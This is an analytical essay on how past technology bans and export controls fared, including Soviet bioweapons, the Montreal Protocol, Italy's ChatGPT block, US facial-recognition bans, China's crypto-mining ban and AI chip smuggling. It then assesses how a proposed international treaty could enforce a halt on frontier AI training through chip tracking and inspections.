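The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no provision for inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

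The Soviet Union was one of the convention's sponsors, but around the time it signed, it began expanding its biological weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories. The network came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible, and nobody could go and check.

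A senior scientist from the Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Researchers then confirmed this by mapping where the victims had been on the day of exposure, and found that the locations formed a narrow strip downwind of the military plant.

A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and its work produces no signal that other countries can detect. A country also doesn't need a large stockpile, because microbes multiply. Governments negotiated for years over a system of declarations and visits to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would miss real cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Fifty years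 after the convention took effect, it still had no inspections.

*Army of None*, a 2018 book by the former US defence official Paul Scharre, counts this convention among the weapons bans that have fared well, in a passage reprinted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Scharre argues that governments hold back when they fear that an enemy will retaliate in kind, and that a complete ban gives them a simple rule to follow. His explanation fits the very rare use of biological weapons in battle, but not their production. A secret arsenal provokes no retaliation, so the ban on production restrained only governments that meant to comply.

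### Did the ozone treaty succeed because it was cheap?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a good case that self-interest led the United States to comply with the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. A US government analysis in the late 1980s estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion over most of a century and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. The estimated benefits to Americans were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, so the United States had no reason to cheat and little need for a treaty.

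That explains very well why the United States pressed for a ban, but it is less convincing for countries that valued the benefits differently. India and China joined after the rich countries promised to pay, and under the trade rules they risked losing export markets if they stayed out. The cost was also low partly because of the treaty, since chemical companies knew from its fixed deadline that anyone who developed a substitute would have customers.

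A ban can cost a country little overall and still leave some businesses with a financial reason to break it. Switching cost China little, and the fund covered much of that, but a foam maker in Shandong could still save money by using the banned gas. The authorities cracked down only after outside scientists found the emissions. The small scale of the cheating supports Sunstein's view, since most of China's foam industry had legal alternatives at a tolerable price and used them. The low cost therefore explains most of the compliance, but monitoring was needed to deal with the exceptions.

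President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 with little loss of American security, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and could have given up its biological weapons with as little loss. It kept its programme going, partly because many of its officials assumed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. Air samples could not have shown whether they were right, and neither side had a right to inspect the other. A forbidden AI training run also produces no seismic waves or telltale gas, so proposals for verifying a halt concentrate on the chips.

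Detection did not stop North Korea's nuclear testing. The monitoring network detected all six of the country's declared tests, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after each one. But North Korea's leaders valued a working bomb more than trade or any substitute or payment on offer.

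## What happened when governments banned AI services, cryptocurrency mining and chip exports?

Governments have blocked chatbots, barred their own police from using facial recognition, outlawed cryptocurrency mining and restricted exports of AI chips. Each measure stopped part of the activity. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, some users looked for a way around the block within days, and programmers' output hardly changed. China's mining ban drove much of the industry abroad, and some of the rest continued in secret. Only the chip controls produced a large black market, which may have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power.

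### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a data breach at OpenAI exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order against the company. The order took effect immediately and was to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, according to AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). It was therefore a conditional moratorium, though many people called it a ban.

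Italy's order against OpenAI rested on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit a company's use of personal data. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites the article and records that the full authority ratified its president's order on April 8. The Garante, Italy's privacy authority, told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it, so OpenAI closed the service to Italian users itself, and the Garante did not have to filter the Italian internet. The order was easy to enforce because OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Europe.

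The Garante objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT produced some false information about people. It also objected that the service was meant for people over 13 but did nothing to check their age (Garante Privacy, 2024). None of these objections concerned the dangers of more capable AI.

OpenAI could meet most of the conditions quickly. In Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the authority offered to suspend the order if the company met its demands on privacy notices, legal basis and people's rights over their data by April 30. OpenAI published fuller notices, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The service returned on April 28. The Garante lifted the block partly on the promise of a proper age-verification system, which was not due until the autumn. It continued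 its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine, which OpenAI said it would appeal.

### Did the block hurt programmers?

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the block as a natural experiment. They collected the public activity of more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured how activity changed between Monday to Thursday of the week before the block and the same days of the week after, then compared the change in Italy with the change in the other three countries. This comparison should cancel out anything that affected programmers in all four countries, such as the approach of Easter.

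Overall, the block had no detectable effect on how much Italians produced. On an average day, about 23 percent of users did some productive work on the site. The block raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", usually a bug report or a request, but few users closed one on any given day even before the block.

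Less experienced programmers seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that novices had been losing time to faulty code from the chatbot, though they admit that the chatbot may just have been a distraction. Their measure of experience is crude, because it counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced.

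In an earlier version of the research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50 percent for two working days. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4 percent of those users published a release on a given day, and the block cut this share by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version and drops the 50 percent figure, which is therefore not a suitable estimate of the losses a ban on AI would cause.

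Both versions found signs that Italians were bypassing the block. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. The number of Italians using a less detectable form of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent, while use of ordinary Tor hardly changed. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, and the search data don't show how many people went on to use a VPN. The share of Italian ChatGPT users who got back in is unknown.

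The study covers four days of a four-week block on one product. GitHub's coding assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Many employers prohibit VPNs on office computers, so people probably bypassed the block more often at home. Programmers relied on AI far less in early 2023 than they do now. The results suggest that a short block on a single chatbot did little economic damage, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a longer or broader one.

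### DeepSeek

The Garante used the same power against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's chatbot became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The regulator asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores, but some people in Italy could still open the website.

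OpenAI had negotiated because it wanted European customers, whereas DeepSeek at first denied that the regulator had any authority over it. Removal from the app stores probably did more than the order to keep new users away, since Apple and Google have large businesses in Italy and DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek did respond to another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 over whether the company adequately warned users about false answers and closed it after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings.

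The order also left DeepSeek's models available in Italy, because the company had published the weights. Anyone there could lawfully download a model or use it through another company's service. The Garante was concerned about the transfer of personal data to China, and running the model outside China avoids that. But if a government feared the model itself, blocking the app would have achieved almost nothing.

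### Facial recognition in American cities

In May 2019 San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to forbid city departments, including the police, to use facial recognition, which compares a picture of a face with a database of known faces. Oakland, Boston, Minneapolis and more than a dozen other places passed similar bans within about two years. Most of these bans apply only to a city's own employees, so federal agents, businesses and residents can still use the technology. Portland, Oregon, also banned it in shops and other private premises open to the public.

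San Francisco drafted its facial recognition ban so broadly that it made city employees' iPhones unlawful, because the phones unlocked by recognising their owner's face. The supervisors amended the ordinance within months.

Breaches are known mainly from police records, because outsiders cannot see an officer run a facial recognition search. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, which adopted a ban in 2020, had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force. San Francisco's police department said that its officers' requests had broken the ordinance and that it had not authorised them, but the city did not penalise the department.

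These are minimum figures, but they are tiny. New York's police, who face no such ban, received 9,850 requests for face comparisons in 2019 alone. At the same rate per resident, San Francisco's police would have received about a thousand a year. Even if there were twenty times as many forbidden searches as documented, the ban prevented almost all of the expected use. Compliance was easier because San Francisco's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, before the ban, so they did not have to give up a tool they used every day.

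Other governments loosened their restrictions or let them expire. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, with murders rising, its council let the police request searches in cases of violent crime. Virginia required the legislature's approval for any use by local police from July 2021, then allowed it under statewide rules a year later. California's three-year suspension of facial recognition on police body cameras expired at the start of 2023 because legislators did not renew it.

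New Orleans had more trouble enforcing its looser rule than San Francisco had with its ban. The council allowed police to use face searches for particular suspects, with regular reports to the council, but did not allow continuous scanning. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning faces in the street and alerting officers to people on a watch list. The network's operator said it had contributed to at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The police chief paused the alerts before the story appeared. The rule was harder to enforce because some face searches were lawful, which made unlawful ones harder to recognise, and because a private group ran the cameras.

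### The European Union's prohibited uses

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI by companies and public bodies. It forbids building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also forbids "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment, and systems that infer emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes.

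The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators could not impose fines until August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for appointing the regulators. No regulator had announced a fine under the prohibitions by the end of 2025. Some companies may have withdrawn forbidden products anyway, but nobody has measured how many.

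Hungary soon tested the rule on police. In March 2025 it let officers use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Pride marches. Digital rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Whether it did depends partly on whether officers compare faces live or afterwards, because the act restricts later searches much less. A government can therefore do much of what the prohibition seems to forbid by running the search later.

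Privacy regulators had already used the GDPR to try to stop the indiscriminate collection of faces. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined the American company Clearview AI a total of about €90 million for building its database from pictures on the internet. Clearview has no office in the EU and maintained that European law did not apply to it, much as DeepSeek did. The AI Act allows bigger fines, but they are no easier to collect from a company with no assets in Europe.

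### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin mining uses far more electricity than using a chatbot or running police face searches. Miners run specialised computers that make vast numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer receives new bitcoins. The hashrate is the total number of guesses per second. In 2021 China decided to stop the industry, citing financial risk and energy use. Provincial governments closed mining sites in May and June, and in September national agencies declared all cryptocurrency mining illegal.

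China had been by far the largest bitcoin mining country, but its share of the world's hashrate fell from about three-quarters in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, before the June crackdown (Rauchs, 2021, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*). In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's figures, it then dropped to zero in July and August.

Bitcoin mining in China rose from zero back to 30.47 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second in September, the month of the national ban, according to Forkast. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) described a sudden rise in covert mining that had made China a major centre again. The Centre reported that China's share of Bitcoin mining was 21.11 percent by January 2022, second only to the United States at 37.84 percent.

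These percentages look more precise than they are. Most miners join a pool, which combines their computers' guesses and divides the reward. The pool's operator can see the internet address each miner connects from. Cambridge used location data from a few pools to estimate the distribution of the whole network. Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* lists BTC.com, Poolin and ViaBTC among them. The estimate is wrong if miners in other pools live in different places, or if miners disguise their addresses, which a ban gives them a strong reason to do.

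Hidden mining probably explains the speed of the recovery. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports Cambridge's suggestion that miners had used foreign addresses to hide their locations until they thought it was safe to reveal them. If so, some of the computers that seemed to restart in September had been running all summer.

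The summer collapse was still largely real. Anyone can estimate the network's total hashrate from how quickly miners find new answers, without knowing where the miners are. The total fell by about half between mid-May and early July 2021, roughly what would happen if nearly all Chinese miners switched off. Some then shipped their computers abroad, and others resumed in secret.

By a rough calculation, around half of China's earlier mining was still missing in January 2022. In April 2021 the network ran at very roughly 150 exahashes per second, and China's 46 percent share was about 70. Its 30 exahashes in September were less than half of that. By January 2022 the network had grown to nearly 190, and China's 21 percent share was about 40. The loss was larger if miners would otherwise have expanded there.

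Cambridge's published series on the location of mining ends in January 2022, and more recent estimates come from the industry. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, which sells data on mining, ranked China third with a 14 percent share, and that cheap surplus electricity in regions such as Xinjiang was attracting miners back. The network had grown several times over since 2021, so 14 percent of it would be more computing power than China's miners had before the ban. The computers had also become much more efficient, so electricity use grew less than computing power.

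Authorities could presumably find more of these sites by checking electricity meters. But local officials and power companies gain from selling electricity that would otherwise go to waste, and they may see miners as harmless. The ban has probably lasted on paper because keeping it causes Beijing few problems if local enforcement is loose.

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining reduced mining worldwide only briefly. Miners moved to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and the network's hashrate had returned to its old level by the end of 2021. Kazakhstan took in so many miners that it ran short of electricity and cut them off the following winter. The ban served its purpose of reducing China's own exposure to the industry, but it would have failed if the aim had been to protect everyone from mining.

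### The changing rules on AI chips

The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and widened the restrictions a year later. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In November 2023 BIS extended the requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they receive the chips. Greenberg Traurig notes that this rule stayed in force when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a much broader worldwide scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. A year after that announcement, BIS had to issue guidance to make this clear.

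Policy on weaker chips changed repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 to fall within the export limits for China. The US government required a licence for it in April 2025 and relaxed the restriction in July, after which China discouraged imports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The seller must show that American buyers will still have enough chips, have an independent laboratory test the chips, and ship no more than half as many to China as to customers in the United States.

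Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed. BIS moved to close that gap on November 16, 2026. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify their end users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain the new licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It is too early to know how much the rule will achieve.

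### How many chips smugglers moved

Three research groups have estimated the size of the smuggling trade. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. That would be about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

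Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper uses the H100, the industry standard in 2023, as its unit because a newer chip can do the work of several older ones. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

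Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips that buyers had diverted or could not account for, according to indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted this total for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000.

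The least certain number in this calculation is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes about 25 percent, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. It chose the figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The two methods agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that this is only weak evidence that the estimates are right.

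A third estimate, which Epoch AI attributes to the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000 H100-equivalents over the same two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates support each other less than they seem to, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method.

Trade statistics are a better check because they do not depend on journalists finding dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia alone, though differences in how customs officers classify goods could explain some of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, also found a pattern of diversion in six months of official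 records and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

The highest recent figure comes from the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, wrote on December 4 that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so this would be enough power for roughly a million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would make the figure in H100-equivalents higher. The SemiAnalysis figure is also more recent than Epoch AI's estimate, and a trade that tripled between 2024 and 2025 could have grown much more since.

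### Why the trade was worth the risk

Smuggled chips sold in China for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and a single server can cost several hundred thousand dollars. Buyers broke no Chinese law, because China does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States controls, so the trade was secret only until the chips reached China. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of the chips online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them.

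Restricting legal chip sales seems to have increased smuggling. During the three months in 2025 when Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips, according to the Financial Times. Grey-market demand appeared to fall when the restriction ended. Cheap legal seed also weakened India's trade in illegal cotton seed without defeating the purpose of the Indian rules, but selling China stronger chips gives it part of what the controls were meant to deny.

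A wilful breach of US export controls can bring 20 years in prison, a much heavier penalty than any Indian farmers face. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. The $2.5 billion is the value of the whole alleged scheme. About $510 million of servers reached China in the spring of 2025, according to the indictment.

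Other cases are smaller. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes three arrests later in March over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The man accused in Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* owns a California technology company. The firm Hao Global made a plea deal over 1,776 H100 chips that prosecutors believe reached China.

The Super Micro arrests came nearly two and a half years after the scheme began in October 2023, according to the indictment. The scheme also survived an inspection, in which Sun allegedly lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to check on servers that were supposed to be in storage but were already in China. Inspectors who count boxes can be fooled, which is one reason for proposals to track every AI chip electronically.

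Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that rents out computing power, is the subject of the largest suspected case but has not been charged. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to late 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary said Commerce had been too slow to restrict sales to the firm. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Export controls are an instrument of foreign policy, so a government can weaken enforcement whenever it wants something else from the target country.

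### What was controlled, and how much of it stopped

| Measure | What the government controlled | Main response | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Access to one company's service | Some bypassing, and other tools | Normal access, for four weeks |
| US city bans on facial recognition | The conduct of public employees | A few requests to other forces | Almost all the searches that might have been expected |
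| China's mining ban | Machines that use a lot of power | Moving abroad, and hidden mining | About half of mining in China at first; little worldwide |
| US chip controls | Traded hardware | Smuggling, renting abroad and Chinese-made chips | Perhaps more than half of China's potential supply |

The last estimate in the table is the roughest. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's, China had about 9 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Nvidia has said that China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue before the controls. If China could have kept a fifth of the world's supply, the controls cut its share by more than half, even with the smuggling. That probably overstates their effect, because American companies increased their spending so much that China's share would have shrunk anyway.

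Substitutes were easiest to find when a government banned one service or banned an activity in one place. An Italian programmer could use another assistant, and a bitcoin mined in Texas is worth the same as one mined in Sichuan. Chinese AI developers had weaker substitutes for the restricted chips. They could buy domestic chips or rent computing power abroad, but neither met all of their demand. Dealers could earn a large margin by supplying the rest, and the chips were small and valuable enough to be worth smuggling.

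Bans on facial recognition held up best, although they carried almost no penalties. A police officer who runs a forbidden search earns nothing from it, and a defence lawyer may find out and challenge the evidence. The officer's incentives are therefore closer to those of the biologists who paused their research than to those of a chip dealer.

The chip controls were also harder to enforce than China's mining ban. Chinese authorities could inspect mining sites and cut off their electricity, and for a few weeks in 2021 they shut down nearly the whole industry. American officials cannot do either at a data centre in China, and the Chinese government has good reason to let it run.

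## Could governments enact and enforce a halt on frontier AI?

A government could probably enforce a halt on large training runs inside its own borders, because these runs need thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies can carry them out. A worldwide halt would be much harder. The United States and China would both have to want it and let each other check compliance, and the halt would come too late for models whose weights people had already copied.

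The table shows scores for the main precedents on the features that helped decide whether each one held. AI is in the last two rows. "Gain" means what a violator stands to earn or win. The scores are rough judgments.

| Case | Visibility of a breach | Suppliers | Ease of copying | Gain | Substitutes | Reach of the enforcer | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops in the EU | High | Few | High | Low | Good | High | Mostly |
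| GM seed in Brazil and India | Low | Many | High | High | Poor | Medium | No |
| Nuclear power | High | Few | Low | High | Good | High | Yes, while in force |
| Risky biological research | Low until publication | Many | Medium | Low | Good | Medium | Mostly |
| Nuclear tests | High | Few | Low | Varies | Varies | Low | Mostly |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Medium | Few | Medium | Medium | Good | Medium | Mostly |
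| Biological weapons | Low | Few | High | Uncertain | Good | Low | Partly |
| Facial recognition by US city police | Medium | Few | High | Low | Good | High | Mostly |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Medium | Many | Medium | High | Good | High | Partly |
| AI chip exports to China | Low | Few | Low | High | Medium | Low | Partly |
| Large AI training runs | High | Few | Low | Very high | Poor | High at home, low abroad | Untested |
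| Copied model weights | Low | Many | Very high | Medium | Medium | Low | Untested |

No single factor explains the results. GM seed multiplies as readily in France as in Brazil, but French farmers had little to gain from planting it. Reactors and AI chips both come from a handful of companies, and restricting them threatened large profits. But governments that wanted reactors shut had them on their own territory, whereas American officials cannot enter a data centre in China.

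### When a breach pays

Breaking a rule pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty.

In 1999, the state of Rio Grande do Sul referred 24 growers to the police for growing illegal soya. Its agriculture secretary believed that 4 percent of the state's soya was illegal, which is equivalent to about 2,400 farms of 50 hectares. If the illegal growers all had farms of that size, each had about a 1 percent chance of being referred. For illustration, a grower who saved $30 a hectare by using smuggled seed would have gained $1,500 a year, so a penalty would have had to exceed $150,000, many times the value of the crop, to deter them. If 30 percent of the soya was illegal, as the seed industry estimated, the penalty would have had to exceed $1 million.

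By contrast, a reactor owner would gain little from an illegal restart. Grid operators would see the reactor's output within hours and could disconnect it, so the owner might earn only one day's profit. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is €480,000 at an assumed profit of €20 per megawatt-hour. Any larger fine would make the restart unprofitable, and the government could also threaten the licences of the company's other power stations.

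Suppose a company expects an extra $20 billion from training the best model, and regulators have an 80 percent chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed $25 billion to deter the company. The heaviest fine under the EU's AI Act, 7 percent of turnover, would cost a company with an assumed $50 billion in revenue only $3.5 billion. Confiscating the model would work better because it removes the gain, and the threat of prison could deter executives who might treat a fine as a business expense.

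The formula works only if punishment after the fact is good enough. He Jiankui went to prison, but by then the edited babies had been born. To prevent a dangerous model, regulators have to find the training run before it finishes.

Governments don't pay fines, so they decide whether to comply on other grounds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI while either could secretly continue. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Cheaper monitoring therefore makes agreement easier, which is a good reason to start by monitoring chips.

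### The most detailed proposal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty with commentary on each article. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country and make its main decisions by consensus. A technical body would run inspections. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train much stronger ones, possibly for decades.

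*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) offers a useful test for plans to enforce a halt, which is whether somebody controls the computing capacity wherever there is enough to break the agreement. A plan therefore has to prevent people from acquiring uncontrolled chips, find the uncontrolled chips that already exist, and keep controlled chips from escaping.

#### Compute thresholds

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. For models that existed before the agreement, the draft caps further training at 10^23 operations.

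Numerical limits have worked in arms control. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But a fixed limit on compute, unlike one on kilotons, would loosen over time, because improved methods produce better models from the same amount of compute.

California's S.B. 1047 shows how quickly a fixed number can go out of date. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, explains that compute was getting cheaper so fast that large models would soon have fallen below the cost limit. The bill let an agency update the compute threshold from 2027 but gave no one the power to lower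 the cost limit. Under political pressure, legislators had also removed a clause covering equally capable models trained with less compute. Scher and colleagues avoid fixed thresholds by letting the head of the technical body change one immediately, though the change needs American and Chinese consent to last beyond thirty days.

#### Moving chips to monitored sites

Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a forbidden training run on hidden chips would be very slow. The limit does much less to protect the cap on retraining older models, because 16 chips running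 at the same speed would reach 10^23 operations in about 73 days.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". For chip searches, that point seems to be well above the 16-chip limit.

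There is good precedent for declaring and inspecting dangerous facilities. Countries declared 97 production plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, monitors more than 700 sites.

Chip smuggling is evidence against the plan, since the smuggled chips already in China may be enough for about 41,000 clusters at the 16-chip limit. But that trade grew where local law allowed it, and under the agreement Chinese police would be looking for the chips. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent, because the government that signed the treaty was itself hiding the laboratories.

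#### Tracking new chips

New chips would be easier to control than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories would stop production if inspectors couldn't track their chips.

A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of each other's former missile factories and weigh or x-ray the vehicles that came out. The Montreal Protocol also counted ozone-depleting chemicals at the factory. The protocol's worst breach came from small workshops, which could not make advanced chips.

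Taiwan is a diplomatic complication because China regards it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, although it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's growing chip industry may be the bigger problem, since tracking its output would depend heavily on Chinese cooperation.

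#### Checking what chips do

A monitored site could break the rules quickly. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, so occasional visits would be useless. The draft calls for continuous checks, including cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check the results. It would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than inference. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify.

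The IAEA already collects data from more than 1,400 cameras, and every American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors. But neither the IAEA nor these inspectors have to look inside computers that hold customers' data or military secrets. Khrushchev's resistance to inspectors shows how strongly governments guard such secrets. To make the rules more acceptable, the draft gives inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, but this could also make those facilities good places to cheat.

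Enforcement may also have become harder since the draft appeared. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance AI research. By September 2026, the sponsors of the American superintelligence bill were saying that models could already automate such research. If so, a data centre that ran only permitted models could still help to develop better ones. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors would find this much harder to detect than training.

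#### Restricting research

The draft would prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical skills.

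Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever produced it. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The 1974 pause on gene-splicing research offers more limited support for a halt on AI research, because the biologists gave up little and only for months, whereas AI researchers would have to give up much of their field for years. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that restrictions on research can be hard to enforce, since its huge workforce kept most of it hidden for years.

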